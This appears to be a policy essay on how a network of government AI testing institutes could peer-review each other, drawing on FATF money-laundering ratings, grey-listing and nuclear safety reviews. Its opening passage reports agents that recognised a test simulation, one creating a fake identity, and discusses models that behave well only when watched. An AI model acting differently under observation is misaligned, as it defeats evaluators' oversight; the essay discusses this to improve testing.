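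All of this is harder when models recognize that they are being tested. In the third exercise, some agents showed signs of knowing they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other in English alone. One agent created a fake identity, used it to apply for a social security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It may have complied because it thought the exercise was a game, in which case the test would overstate the danger. If a model behaves well only when it expects to be watched, the test would understate the danger.

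If a model recognizes the same test in every laboratory, all the institutes may get the same distorted score, and E will be close to zero. To find out which institutes catch this behaviour, an organizer could also plant it by training a model to act safely whenever it sees a certain phrase. But the organizer would have chosen that phrase, whereas nobody has a full list of the clues a company's model might pick up. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, such as a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub that accepts the same commands as the real one. Reviewers could also run the same tasks twice, once in a realistic setting and once with obvious signs of a test. If the two scores differed, the institute's result depended on what the model had noticed. If they were the same, the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

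## How ratings are set and why they can be too generous

Reviewers who have read an institute's logs and repeated its tests still have to decide how good its work was. The institute will usually hope for a better rating than the reviewers have in mind. Countries under FATF review usually hope for the same, and they get many chances to argue for a better rating.

### The path of a rating

FATF assessors agree on preliminary effectiveness ratings in the last two or three days of their visit. Under FATF's 2022 procedures, the plenary discusses the report at least 27 weeks later.

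| Stage | Who can argue | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, which the assessors write in six weeks | The country, for four weeks | The assessors |
| Second draft, four weeks later | The country and the outside reviewers, for three weeks | The assessors |
| Face-to-face meeting, at least eight weeks before the plenary | The country | The assessors |
| Circulation to all members, six weeks before the plenary | Every delegation, in writing, for two weeks | The chairs of a working group, who pick five to seven issues for discussion |
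| Working group and plenary | The members, the assessors and the country | The members, by consensus |
| Final checks | The country, on accuracy and typing errors; then a last quality review | The plenary, which keeps the final say on wording |

The process of setting technical ratings starts earlier. The country can dispute a first draft about five months before the visit, and a second draft that includes preliminary ratings three months before the visit.

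The country under review can argue at nearly every stage, while no outsider comments on the effectiveness ratings until the second draft. The outside reviewers, whose job includes pointing out conflicts with earlier decisions, are the most likely to argue for a lower rating. They cannot change the report themselves, but the assessors must tell the members how they responded to these comments. The country also sees the comments, so a reviewer who thinks a rating is too generous has to say so in front of officials who may later review the reviewer's own country.

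Changing a rating in the assessors' draft requires consensus, so a rival can block a country's attempt to raise its rating, and a friend can block everyone else's attempt to lower one that is too generous. Members also have little time to debate changes, because a report contains 51 ratings and the plenary discussion lasts three or four hours. Most ratings are probably published as the assessors left them after months of contact with the country.

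### Three different complaints

People who call FATF ratings too generous may mean grade inflation, where assessors have become more generous to every country and the same performance earns a better rating than it once did. They may mean leniency towards particular countries, where two governments perform equally well but one gets a better rating. Or they may mean that governments prepare for the test by passing laws and finishing paperwork shortly before assessors visit, without catching any more criminals.

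Each complaint needs different evidence. Showing inflation would require comparing the ratings that the same performance earned at different dates. Showing leniency towards particular countries would require a measure of performance that did not come from the assessors. Showing preparation would require observing the country well before the visit and well after it.

### Littrell's study of 106 jurisdictions

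A central banker in The Bahamas has made the most detailed statistical case for leniency. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, collected the ratings of the 106 jurisdictions that had received a fourth-round report by April 2021. Littrell gave each rating a number from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), squared it so that bad ratings weighed more, and ranked the jurisdictions by their average on each scale. Other ways of scoring produced nearly the same order. These ten jurisdictions had the largest gaps between their two ranks:

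| Jurisdiction | Effectiveness rank | Technical compliance rank |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 77 |
| New Zealand | 6 | 72 |
| Switzerland | 8 | 55 |
| Australia | 13 | 81 |
| Canada | 24 | 83 |
| Cayman Islands | 74 | 4 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 74 | 7 |
| Iceland | 78 | 10 |
| Mauritius | 82 | 10 |
| Vanuatu | 102 | 9 |

Littrell found the American ranks hard to believe and concluded that effectiveness ratings have a very large bias in favour of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But a gap between the ranks does not prove a mistake, because the scales measure different things. A large country can have incomplete laws but energetic prosecutors, while a small island can copy every model law but have hardly any cases to prove its effectiveness.

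Littrell also ran regressions, which estimate how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. The regressions covered 61 majority-white and majority-black jurisdictions and accounted for the size of the economy and income per head. The regression for effectiveness also accounted for technical rank.

| Factor | Technical compliance rank | Effectiveness rank |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four former colonies | 57 places worse | 18 places better, not statistically significant |
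| Small island | 19 places better, not statistically significant | 20 places worse |
| Majority-black population | 8 places worse, not statistically significant | 22 places worse |

These results support the claim about the four former colonies much less than the raw ranks do. The 18-place advantage in effectiveness comes from comparing each of the four with a country that has an equally bad technical rank. In the regression, each place of technical rank is associated with 0.27 of a place in effectiveness, so the 57-place gap in technical rank accounts for about 15 of the 18 places. Compared only with countries of similar size and income, the four have unusually poor technical compliance but rank about three places better on effectiveness, which is almost nothing.

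The same calculation still places small islands about 15 places lower and majority-black jurisdictions about 24 places lower, so those patterns are harder to dismiss. Assessors may mark such countries down unfairly, or the countries may have weaker police forces, courts and statistics than their income suggests. Littrell's regressions include no measure of how well a government works, and Littrell stresses that a racial difference in ratings is not the same as racism. Many of the lower-ranked jurisdictions also belong to regional bodies that organize their own reviews, so having different examiners may explain part of the gap.

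Littrell could not choose between these explanations without an independent measure of effectiveness, and none exists. The closest substitute in the study is an experiment by the academics Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They approached banks around the world as would-be customers and recorded how many were willing to open an account without proper documents. On this measure, 21% of majority-white countries and 30% of the others fell into the worst quarter. In the FATF's effectiveness ratings, the figures were 3% and 39%. This gives some support to the charge of leniency, but the experiment covers only how banks treat new customers. A country with careless banks might still investigate and convict many launderers.

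Littrell's argument about where dirty money goes is weaker. Most dirty money appears to flow to rich countries, but most clean money does too. A country with a large share of the world's wealth could attract more dirty money than any other and still be better than most at catching it.

Littrell wrote in a personal capacity but had a stake in the findings, having worked for the central bank of a small island state that the FATF system had rated. This is less of a concern because the ratings are public and anyone can repeat the calculations. Littrell also admits that critics could fairly accuse the study of torturing the data by fitting so many variables to 61 cases. The study establishes a pattern that the FATF ought to explain, but it doesn't show that the better-rated countries deserved lower ratings.

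### The dispute over the United Kingdom's report

A leak in 2018 showed more directly how ratings and wording can change. Koos Couvée, a reporter for the trade news service ACAMS moneylaundering.com, obtained an advance copy of the FATF's report on the United Kingdom. His article, *UK Defenses Against Money Launderers Effective*, cites a person who attended the plenary that October and said British delegates had persuaded other members to raise three ratings from substantial to high, covering terrorist financing, the financing of weapons proliferation and the abuse of non-profit groups. The delegates also tried to raise the moderate ratings for supervision and the use of financial intelligence, but failed. Many Commonwealth countries supported them, while Germany, France, the EU and the United States did not.

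This account of the meeting comes from one anonymous source. The numbers are also uncertain, since the October article counted two high ratings in the report and the published version had four.

Couvée's comparison of the two texts, in *FATF Dilutes Criticism of UK Anti-Money Laundering Efforts in Final Report*, is firmer evidence. Couvée found that the report published in December kept the draft's ratings but softened its criticism, so someone who followed only the ratings would have missed the changes. The published report dropped a passage doubting whether British penalties deterred large firms, a call for an independent review of how the country's financial intelligence unit works, and advice that the financial regulator should examine more firms more often. Hawley, in *Whitewashing the UK*, adds that a call for "moderate improvements" in supervision became one for "only minor improvements".

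Hawley, then policy director of the campaign group Corruption Watch, accused the British government of lobbying its way to a good result. Three campaign groups also called the substantial rating for investigation and prosecution "generous", partly because the authorities had never prosecuted a bank, according to Mondaq's *UK receives top ranking globally for anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures*. Hawley points out that most of the country's about 1,200 annual convictions were for minor drug-related offences. Campaigners had asked several times to put their wider concerns to the assessors but were unsuccessful, so the assessors heard much more from people who wanted a good rating than from people who doubted it was deserved.

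The British government could reply that countries are entitled to correct mistakes and that some of the deleted sentences may have been wrong. The members who agreed to three upgrades also refused others, which suggests that they were not simply doing a partner a favour. The final report still criticized the government for deliberately limiting its financial intelligence unit and leaving it short of staff. The dispute shows that a well-prepared government can make a report more favourable after the assessors have finished their draft, but it doesn't show which version was more accurate.

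### Whether ratings have risen over time

Technical compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%, according to FATF (2022), which drew on reviews of 120 jurisdictions. Effectiveness figures were much lower.

| | Compliant or largely compliant | High or substantial effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

The trade publication AML Intelligence called the claimed rise "creative", because the FATF gives no country an overall technical rating. The 76% seems to be an average across the 40 Recommendations. Only four jurisdictions had passed all 40, including Malta, which was on the FATF's grey list at the time.

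Many countries had changed their laws, so the rise, even taken at face value, is not evidence of inflated ratings. The technical figures include re-ratings given after countries' reviews. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, such re-ratings raised the share of countries passing from 51% to 75%. The United Kingdom passed 38 Recommendations in 2018 and 39 after a later re-rating, according to Counter Terror Business' *UK makes progress with Financial Action Taskforce recommendations*.

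Re-ratings tend to raise the average. Under the current procedures, countries should ask to be re-rated on the Recommendations they failed. A country whose law has become weaker faces a new assessment only if somebody notices and the plenary asks for one, or if the FATF has revised that part of the standard. The published average could therefore rise above the true level even if every assessor were strict.

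Effectiveness ratings began only with the fourth round, so the fifth round allows the first comparison between rounds. Its early results do not look generous. Belgium passed 33 of the 40 Recommendations, but its effectiveness ratings were nine moderate, two substantial and none high, according to ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reported on 1 December that the United States received a low rating for the transparency of company ownership. The result put the country under closer monitoring.

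These results do not prove that assessors have become stricter either. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* puts the two rounds in separate tables and notes that the standards have changed. The United States had already received one low rating for the same weakness in 2016, and its government has since loosened the rules. In March 2025 it stopped requiring domestic companies to report their owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). An assessor as strict as before could easily have given another low rating.

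No evidence shows that FATF ratings have inflated over time, but the available figures cannot rule it out because the standards, the countries' laws and the assessors all changed together. The FATF could check by asking newly trained assessors to rate some old case files with the names and dates removed.

There is better evidence that countries prepare for the visit. In a sample of 59 reports, the FATF found that nearly two-thirds of countries had completed their risk assessments in the year before the assessors arrived. For more than half of all countries, it was their first. Preparing late did not necessarily earn them a good rating, since officials had little time to act on the findings, which the FATF gives as a common reason for low effectiveness.

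Preparing for an evaluation can also bring real improvement. Keatinge, of the think tank RUSI, told Couvée that the United Kingdom deserved considerable credit for using the evaluation as a reason to strengthen its system, and then asked what would keep up the pressure afterwards.

### A simple model of reciprocity

A simple model shows when reviewers would go easy on people who will later review them. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A reviewer gains V from giving an accurate rating, perhaps in professional reputation or because the reviewer's own government relies on the result. If the reviewed institute takes offence, it can retaliate when its turn comes to review the reviewer's institute, at a cost of C. If p is the chance that it will get that turn, the reviewer is candid when

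V > p × C

Suppose V is 3, C is 10, and the members draw each review team by lot, with no more than one person from any member. In a body of 40 members, about the size of the FATF, a given member has a 5/39 chance of having someone on a team of five. In a body of ten, the chance is 5/9.

| Members | Team size | p | p × C | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 0.13 | 1.3 | Candid |
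| 10 | 5 | 0.56 | 5.6 | Lenient |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 3.3 | Lenient |
| 10 | 2 | 0.22 | 2.2 | Candid |

With teams of five, a reviewer in the larger body stays candid until the harm from retaliation reaches 7.8 times the value of accuracy. In the smaller body, the limit is 1.8 times. Smaller teams reduce the danger of retaliation but have fewer of the skills a review needs.

With teams of four, the Network could ensure that no two institutes review each other. It could arrange the ten institutes in a circle and have the next four clockwise review each one. With teams of five, some institutes would have to review each other, because there would be 50 reviewer assignments and only 45 possible pairs of institutes. But a fixed circle would conflict with a draw by lot, and it might assign an institute reviewers who lacked the right skills or had worked there.

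The model leaves out important ways for institutes to retaliate. They could act outside the reviews, for instance by leaving a critic out of a joint test. And if all members discussed every report, as they do at the FATF, an offended member would always get a chance to retaliate, however large the body was.

The FATF's regional bodies also fit the model poorly. The smallest has only seven members, so reciprocity should make its reviewers very lenient, yet members of the regional bodies have far fewer good effectiveness ratings than the FATF's own members. These members may have performed so badly that even a lenient reviewer could not give them good ratings. A better test would compare small and large regional bodies whose members have similar incomes and similar results in an outside check such as the bank experiment.

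### Reviews without grades

Nuclear reviewers, such as IRRS teams, give no grades, only recommendations and suggestions, which avoids arguments over ratings. A government can't spend months trying to turn a "substantial" rating into a "high" one, and journalists can't rank countries by adding up ratings that may not be comparable. Ministers also can't cite a top grade, as the British government did in 2018 when it said it was "leading the world in the fight against illicit finance".

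Without grades, however, readers cannot easily tell how serious a problem is. If one regulator receives six recommendations and another twelve, the second may be worse, or its reviewers may have looked harder. Readers also struggle to judge whether a country has improved since its last review.

Leniency is harder to detect in a review without grades. Littrell could look for suspicious patterns because the FATF publishes 51 ratings for each country in the same form. Nobody could do the same with a few paragraphs of agreed prose. A review without grades is also still open to lobbying, since British officials seem to have softened the wording of their report after the ratings were settled.

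### Grading the AI institutes

The institutes should use grades, but apply them to particular capability claims, like those the metrology institutes make. Reviewers could rate the elicitation, scoring and records behind each claim separately, on the four levels from low to high. They should not combine these ratings, because an institute that kept perfect logs of tests with poor elicitation would get a respectable average even though its results were misleading.

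Four rating levels seem about right. If the only ratings were pass and fail, every argument would be about one threshold, and reviewers would hesitate to fail a partner over a moderate fault. With ten levels, reviewers would have to make finer distinctions than they could support after a short visit. They would also keep the separate mark "not shown" for work they could not see.

To make lobbying visible, each reviewer should record a rating and the reasons for it before talking to the rest of the team. The team would then agree on draft ratings, and the published report would give the draft and final ratings and explain any change. Under this rule, readers of the British report would have seen which three ratings had gone up and why. Reviewers might soften drafts they knew would be published. Publishing the team's draft but not the individual ratings would reduce this risk, because an offended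 institute would not know whom to blame.

Ten institutes would provide too few cases for statistics like Littrell's to detect leniency. But reviewers of AI tests can get the independent measure that the FATF lacks. If they rated an institute's elicitation as substantial, and other teams with the same resources got far higher scores from the same model in the next proficiency test, the rating was probably too generous. One such case could be an honest mistake. If five ratings were wrong and all five were too high, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because five errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low would all be too high only one time in 32. The members could then check whether the reviewers had been most generous to the institutes due to review them next.

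Grade inflation needs a different check. The members could write a file on an invented institute whose work has known faults, and include it among the training exercises in every round. If reviewers rated the institute's elicitation as moderate in one round and substantial four years later, their standards would have slipped. The members would have to keep the file secret and change its surface details, since reviewers who recognized it would repeat the earlier rating.

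Reviewers could detect preparation for the visit by randomly sampling tests the institute ran in the year before it learned the date, and others it ran several months after the visit. If staff read a third of the failed transcripts in the weeks around the visit and almost none at other times, the reviewers should rate the institute on its ordinary practice and include both figures in the report.

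## What follows a critical finding

Suppose reviewers give the institute with the hacking tasks a low rating for elicitation, and every attempt to raise the rating fails. The institute can still carry on as before. Other governments can make that difficult by publishing the finding, by following up after an agreed time to check whether the institute has corrected the fault, or by imposing a sanction that lasts until it has. A review can use any of these without the others, and existing reviews combine them very differently.

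### The road to the grey list

Every FATF report comes with a list of key recommended actions, which the country should complete within three years. The ratings determine who checks its progress. FATF's October 2024 procedures give extra weight to six of the 40 Recommendations. These cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. In the table, a country fails a Recommendation if assessors rate it partially compliant or non-compliant.

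| Track | Ratings that lead to it (any one is enough) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | None of those below | The country reports on its own progress after three years |
| Enhanced follow-up | Five partially compliant ratings; one non-compliant rating; one of the six key Recommendations failed; moderate effectiveness in six areas; low effectiveness in one | Foreign experts analyse its progress after three years |
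| Referral for possible listing | 15 Recommendations failed; three of the six failed; low or moderate effectiveness in nine areas, with at least two low; low effectiveness in six | An observation period, usually of 12 months |

Belgium's nine moderate effectiveness ratings were more than enough for enhanced follow-up but did not lead to referral, because none of its ratings was low. Thresholds like these give governments a strong reason to contest individual ratings. A country with seven moderate ratings and two low ones qualifies for referral, but may avoid it by getting one low rating raised.

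If a country in enhanced follow-up has not fully or largely completed its actions after three years, the FATF sends a mission to its ministers within six months. The FATF can then declare publicly that the country falls short of the standards, and its President can raise the question of suspending or ending the country's membership.

A referred country has an observation period before the FATF can add it to the grey list. The FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money, a measure of the cash and deposits in an economy. A country that largely completes its actions during the observation period is not listed. Otherwise the FATF draws up a revised action plan with deadlines, asks the government for a high-level political commitment, and adds the country to the list. The country then reports on its progress, normally at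 every second plenary. If it misses most of its deadlines, the FATF can call on banks everywhere to look more closely at business with that country, and later call for countermeasures. In October 2026 Iran and North Korea faced countermeasures and Myanmar faced the call for closer scrutiny, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

Before a country can leave the FATF's grey list, at least five people must visit it, all of whom should have followed its case throughout. They normally spend two days there, meet officials, private firms and a minister, and check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. The FATF listed Monaco in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Monaco's reforms passed a preliminary check two years later, but it still needed the visit (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid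 to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). The FATF removed it on 30 October 2026, 28 months after listing it.

*FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the grey list on the same day as Monaco, while Vietnam stayed on it with a warning about slow reform. FATF's June list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), had 22 jurisdictions, including Kenya, whose AI institute belongs to the Network.

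A two-day visit is enough to confirm that a law is in force, but not that prosecutors will keep using it. The FATF reduces this problem by sending people who already know the country's progress reports. It also discourages secrecy, because a government that refuses timely publication of its mutual evaluation becomes subject to the listing process for that reason alone.

### What listing does to laws and money

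The FATF cannot fine a country or close its banks. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors do the enforcing by restricting capital to countries the FATF has listed. UCLA's summary of Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds that when foreign banks cut their lending, banks in the listed country lose business and press their own government for new laws.

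Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to the FATF's standard faster than other countries did. This is fairly good evidence that listing changes laws. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, since a government might also act out of embarrassment or because the FATF had given it a clear list of things to do.

If the explanation is right, money should flow away from listed countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF study, estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, a very large effect. The study used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows, such as growth and interest rates, to account for.

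A newer study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), finds a smaller effect. It applies the same general approach to banking transactions, capital flows and currency trading, and estimates that inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compares flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and finds a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. A country's long-standing weaknesses can't easily explain such a sudden drop, because banks already knew about them. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain.

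For a country that produces $10 billion of goods and services in a quarter, the main estimates imply a loss of $130–260 million in inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the loss comes back after delisting, which would leave this country $39–156 million short each quarter. They suggest that foreign banks cut ties with a listed country faster than they rebuild them.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, re-examined Morse's evidence on investment and found that the effect rested on ten countries and vanished in the full sample. Lagarda and Verastegui describe several earlier studies with similar results:

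| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking |
| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | Share prices and exchange rates around FATF statements | Negligible short-run effects |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly records from SWIFT, the bank messaging network | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
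| Balakina and colleagues (2017) | Annual data on 126 countries | No consistent effect on the growth of foreign claims |

Some of this disagreement comes from the data. A sharp fall in one quarter can be hard to see in annual figures, which also reflect the year's other events. Banks may also start to withdraw while the FATF is still examining the country, so little changes on the day of the listing. Studies with monthly or quarterly data tend to find effects, and I expect them to be more accurate than the annual ones.

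A government may also reform because it fears losing capital, even if the loss would be small. The evidence that listing speeds up new laws is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it does so. None of these studies shows that listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that theirs does not.

### Who bears the cost

A country that wants to leave the FATF's list quickly will start with the changes that a visiting team can verify most easily. It can pass a law in a month but may need years to train investigators. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance and damage their economies. Other research links listing to less development aid and less lending by international institutions. These are correlations, and donors may be reacting to the same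 weaknesses as the FATF, but such losses would fall on people with no say in how their government supervises banks.

The pressure also varies by country. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mostly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. A rich country with large banks of its own would have less to fear from the same listing.

The FATF has responded by changing who gets listed. FATF (2024) expects its new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round. The least developed countries can also get a two-year observation period. According to the announcement, the FATF will not prioritize these countries for listing unless its members agree that they pose a significant risk. By contrast, the October 2024 procedures exempt a country above the $10 billion threshold only if the reviewing group reaches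 consensus that it does not pose a significant risk, so a single objector could block the exemption.

Keatinge, of RUSI, wanted the FATF to combine relief for poor countries with higher standards for the financial centres that handle illicit money, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). Otherwise, the FATF would ease pressure on countries with little illicit money without increasing it on those with a lot.

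### Japan's review in 2007

There is no grey list for nuclear regulators. Japan's experience before the Fukushima accident shows that little may happen after a review that carries no sanction and sets no date for a return visit.

An IRRS team visited Japan in June 2007 to review its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote safety guides and checked NISA's work. The team recommended that Japan clarify the roles of the two bodies, especially in producing the guides. It was much milder about independence, judging that NISA was in effect independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggesting that the law could make this clearer.

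Japan had done neither before the accident in March 2011. NISA was still part of the ministry, the two bodies still shared responsibility for safety, and no follow-up mission had taken place. In its report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government acknowledged that it had been unclear who was primarily responsible for protecting the public in an emergency. In 2012, it replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry.

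The parliamentary inquiry went much further than the 2007 team. As Čavoški notes, it called the accident a man-made disaster that resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear energy, so the 2007 team had good grounds for a stronger finding. Follow-up on its own would not have helped much, since a return visit would only have checked whether Japan had carried out a mild suggestion.

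The danger from tsunamis was outside the team's task, because an IRRS mission examines how a regulator works and does not recalculate the hazards at each plant. TEPCO estimated only in 2008, after the visit, that a wave could exceed 15 metres, and it gave NISA that estimate four days before the accident. A follow-up team in 2009 or 2010 might have asked which safety estimates NISA was still waiting for, but it is impossible to know whether NISA would have mentioned this one or whether TEPCO could have built defences in time.

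### Return visits

A follow-up mission normally takes place two to four years after the first. The visitors go through the earlier recommendations and mark each as closed or open. They can also close an unfinished recommendation if the regulator has made enough progress that they trust it to finish. This is sensible when a law is still before parliament, but it also lets the visitors close a recommendation on the basis of a promise.

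A full mission to Japan's new regulator in January 2016 found that the law did not let its inspectors work flexibly enough. Parliament changed the law in 2017. The follow-up team came in January 2020, and the new inspection system started that April. The approaching follow-up may have helped, but the regulator had also been set on reform since the accident, so it probably welcomed the 2016 recommendation.

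The same procedure can thus produce change or nothing, depending on whether the host wants change. European Union law removes part of this choice through a 2009 directive that requires member states to invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years, although that is a long time to leave a serious fault uncorrected.

### Confidential ratings with a price

A critical review can hurt a company even if it is never published. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years and rates it from 1, the best, to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but the industry's chief executives learn how their competitors did. The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also takes the ratings into account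 when it sets premiums.

The insurer has a direct interest in accurate ratings, because it would have to pay if a plant that INPO rated too generously had an accident. The companies own the insurer, so they would share the loss. INPO's inspectors can ask staff for frank answers because the press won't see them.

Secrecy can also make criticism less effective. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. INPO's president sent the owner's board a damning assessment only after the shutdown, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's private pressure worked much better once a public regulator had closed the plant.

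Governments do not insure their AI institutes against bad evaluations, so the Network could not copy the premiums. It could instead look for others who lose money or are put at risk when an institute is wrong, and make sure they see the rating.

### When governments feel pressure

Most peer reviews between governments carry no sanctions and rely on embarrassment. Carraro and Jongen (2018), in *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, studied how openness affects such reviews. They surveyed people involved in two United Nations reviews, one on human rights and one on corruption, and interviewed 43 of them. Openness increased the pressure participants perceived, but made it harder for governments to learn from each other. It also did not seem to ensure that the reviews treated all states equally.

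In later work with Thomas Conzelmann, the two researchers compared five reviews and found that pressure from peers and from the public varied considerably. The differences depended on how governments had designed the review and whether participants accepted that applying pressure was part of its purpose, not on the review's subject or the expertise of the people involved. If this holds for AI, the members of the Network would need to agree from the start that reviews may embarrass them.

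Another comparison suggests that a review can have authority without being fully open. *The authority of peer reviews among states* draws on a survey and 45 interviews about three anti-corruption reviews. Officials considered the review run by GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, the most authoritative, though GRECO publishes a country's full report only if that country consents. The article attributes the differences in authority to membership, design and the kinds of officials who take part. GRECO has 49 members and relies mostly on anti-corruption experts, while the United Nations review covers 183 states and involves more diplomats.

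Authority here means officials think it right to defer to the review. The research did not measure whether governments carried out the recommendations, so GRECO's lead in authority does not show that its reviews achieve more. People may also respect a review partly because it is gentle on them.

The OECD's review of laws against foreign bribery offers a useful compromise. Its members discuss each report in private so they can speak freely, then publish it even if the reviewed country objects. A country cannot move on to the next phase until it has dealt sufficiently with the recommendations from the last one, and members can make it repeat a round. Some credit the review with building the support the United Kingdom needed to pass its Bribery Act.

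| Review | Publication | Follow-up | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Expected; refusal leads to the listing process | After three years, or sooner after referral | Grey list, then stronger warnings |
| OECD, foreign bribery | Always | Before the next phase | None, but a country may have to repeat a round |
| GRECO | With the country's consent | Regular progress reports | None, but a special procedure adds pressure |
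| IRRS | With the host's agreement | A return visit, if the host asks | None |
| INPO | Confidential | About every two years | Higher insurance premiums |

### What the AI institutes could do

The Network would have to start with follow-up, since it cannot grey-list countries as the FATF does and banks will not charge a country more because its institute tests models poorly. Follow-up would have to run on a much shorter timetable than the FATF's because AI models and testing methods change so quickly. An institute could fix its logging within a month or two and its elicitation within perhaps six months.

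Follow-up could also be more convincing than a FATF exit visit. Reviewers could bring new tasks and an open model and repeat the part of the review that the institute failed, rather than ask whether it had adopted a new procedure. If a second team with the same budget could no longer raise the score by more than the agreed margin, the reviewers would close the finding. The repeat test would take a few days and would not depend on anyone's promises.

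If the fault remained, the members would have four main options. One is to publish the unresolved finding alongside the institute's reply. The members should agree in advance that publication is automatic once the deadline passes, except for details that could help an attacker, so that the institute's allies can't delay it. UK AISI published its own commitments after its July 2026 incident, and reviewers could treat similar commitments the same way.

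A critical finding would probably have a moderate effect. An institute that depends on companies to lend it unreleased models would not want an unresolved finding about its security made public. A government that had lost interest in its institute might not care, or might use the finding as an excuse to cut the institute's budget. The published text should therefore make clear whether the fault lies with the institute or with a lack of money, legal powers or access.

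Governments could also refuse to rely on a result. This is the strongest option available now, because the institute's reports are meant to earn other governments' trust and any government can refuse alone. As in metrology, a refusal should apply only to particular claims, so a critical finding about an institute's hacking tests would not justify rejecting its work on biology.

The refusal should also depend on whether the fault makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. If an institute with poor elicitation reports that a model solved 12 tasks and is harmless, other governments should set that conclusion aside. If it reports that the model solved 60 and is dangerous, they should take the warning seriously, provided the scoring was sound, because better testers would probably have gotten the model to solve even more.

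This option is limited because many governments have nothing to use instead. Kenya could announce that it no longer trusted a British result, but it would still have to decide what to do about the model. Refusal would have the most influence if several institutes refused together and one offered to repeat the test.

Suspension from joint work is the closest equivalent to the FATF's threat against a country's membership, and in most cases it would be the worst choice. It would hurt small institutes, which learn from the exercises and depend on the leaders' tools, far more than large ones. The US institute did not join the July 2025 exercise, so excluding it from the next would hardly be a punishment. The Network would also lose people it needs, such as the Kenyan staff who can mark answers in Kiswahili. It would be better to bar an institute from leading an exercise on the subject of its open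 finding but still let it take part. Leading institutes would lose some prestige, and the others could still improve.

Recognition by regulators could eventually be stronger than any of these. If regulators in several countries accepted an institute's test as evidence, but only for claims that had passed peer review, a company could test a model once instead of once per country. It would therefore prefer to work with a recognized institute. An institute that lost recognition would lose access to models, and its government would hear complaints from companies as well as foreign officials. The pressure would come from outside the Network, as it does when banks put pressure on countries that the FATF lists.

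For now this is mostly a possibility. Many of the institutes have no domestic regulator that could use their results, and recognition matters little where no law requires a test. The EU AI Office, the obvious body to go first, is a member of the Network. If it decided whose tests counted in Europe, it would be judging its own reviewers, and an institute due to review the Office might hesitate to criticize it. The Office could reduce this conflict by publishing its conditions in advance and applying the reviewers' ratings mechanically, with no discretion to reward or punish a particular institute.

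## Political pressure on reviewers and reviewed

An institute could go easy on the EU AI Office for fear of losing recognition in Europe, even if nobody had pressured it. Governments also apply pressure deliberately. They can resist a strict standard while the members are writing it, lobby for a better verdict during a review, or control who gets the evidence. Each tactic calls for a different defence. For example, a voting rule that protects a verdict does not help an institute that cannot obtain the model it is supposed to test.

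### How governments weakened the nuclear rules

Soon after the Fukushima accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's peer reviews and safety standards compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015).

Switzerland tried something narrower in December 2013, proposing an amendment to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the design and construction of plants. The amendment would have required governments to make sure that plants were designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. Governments would also have had to apply these aims to reactors already in operation.

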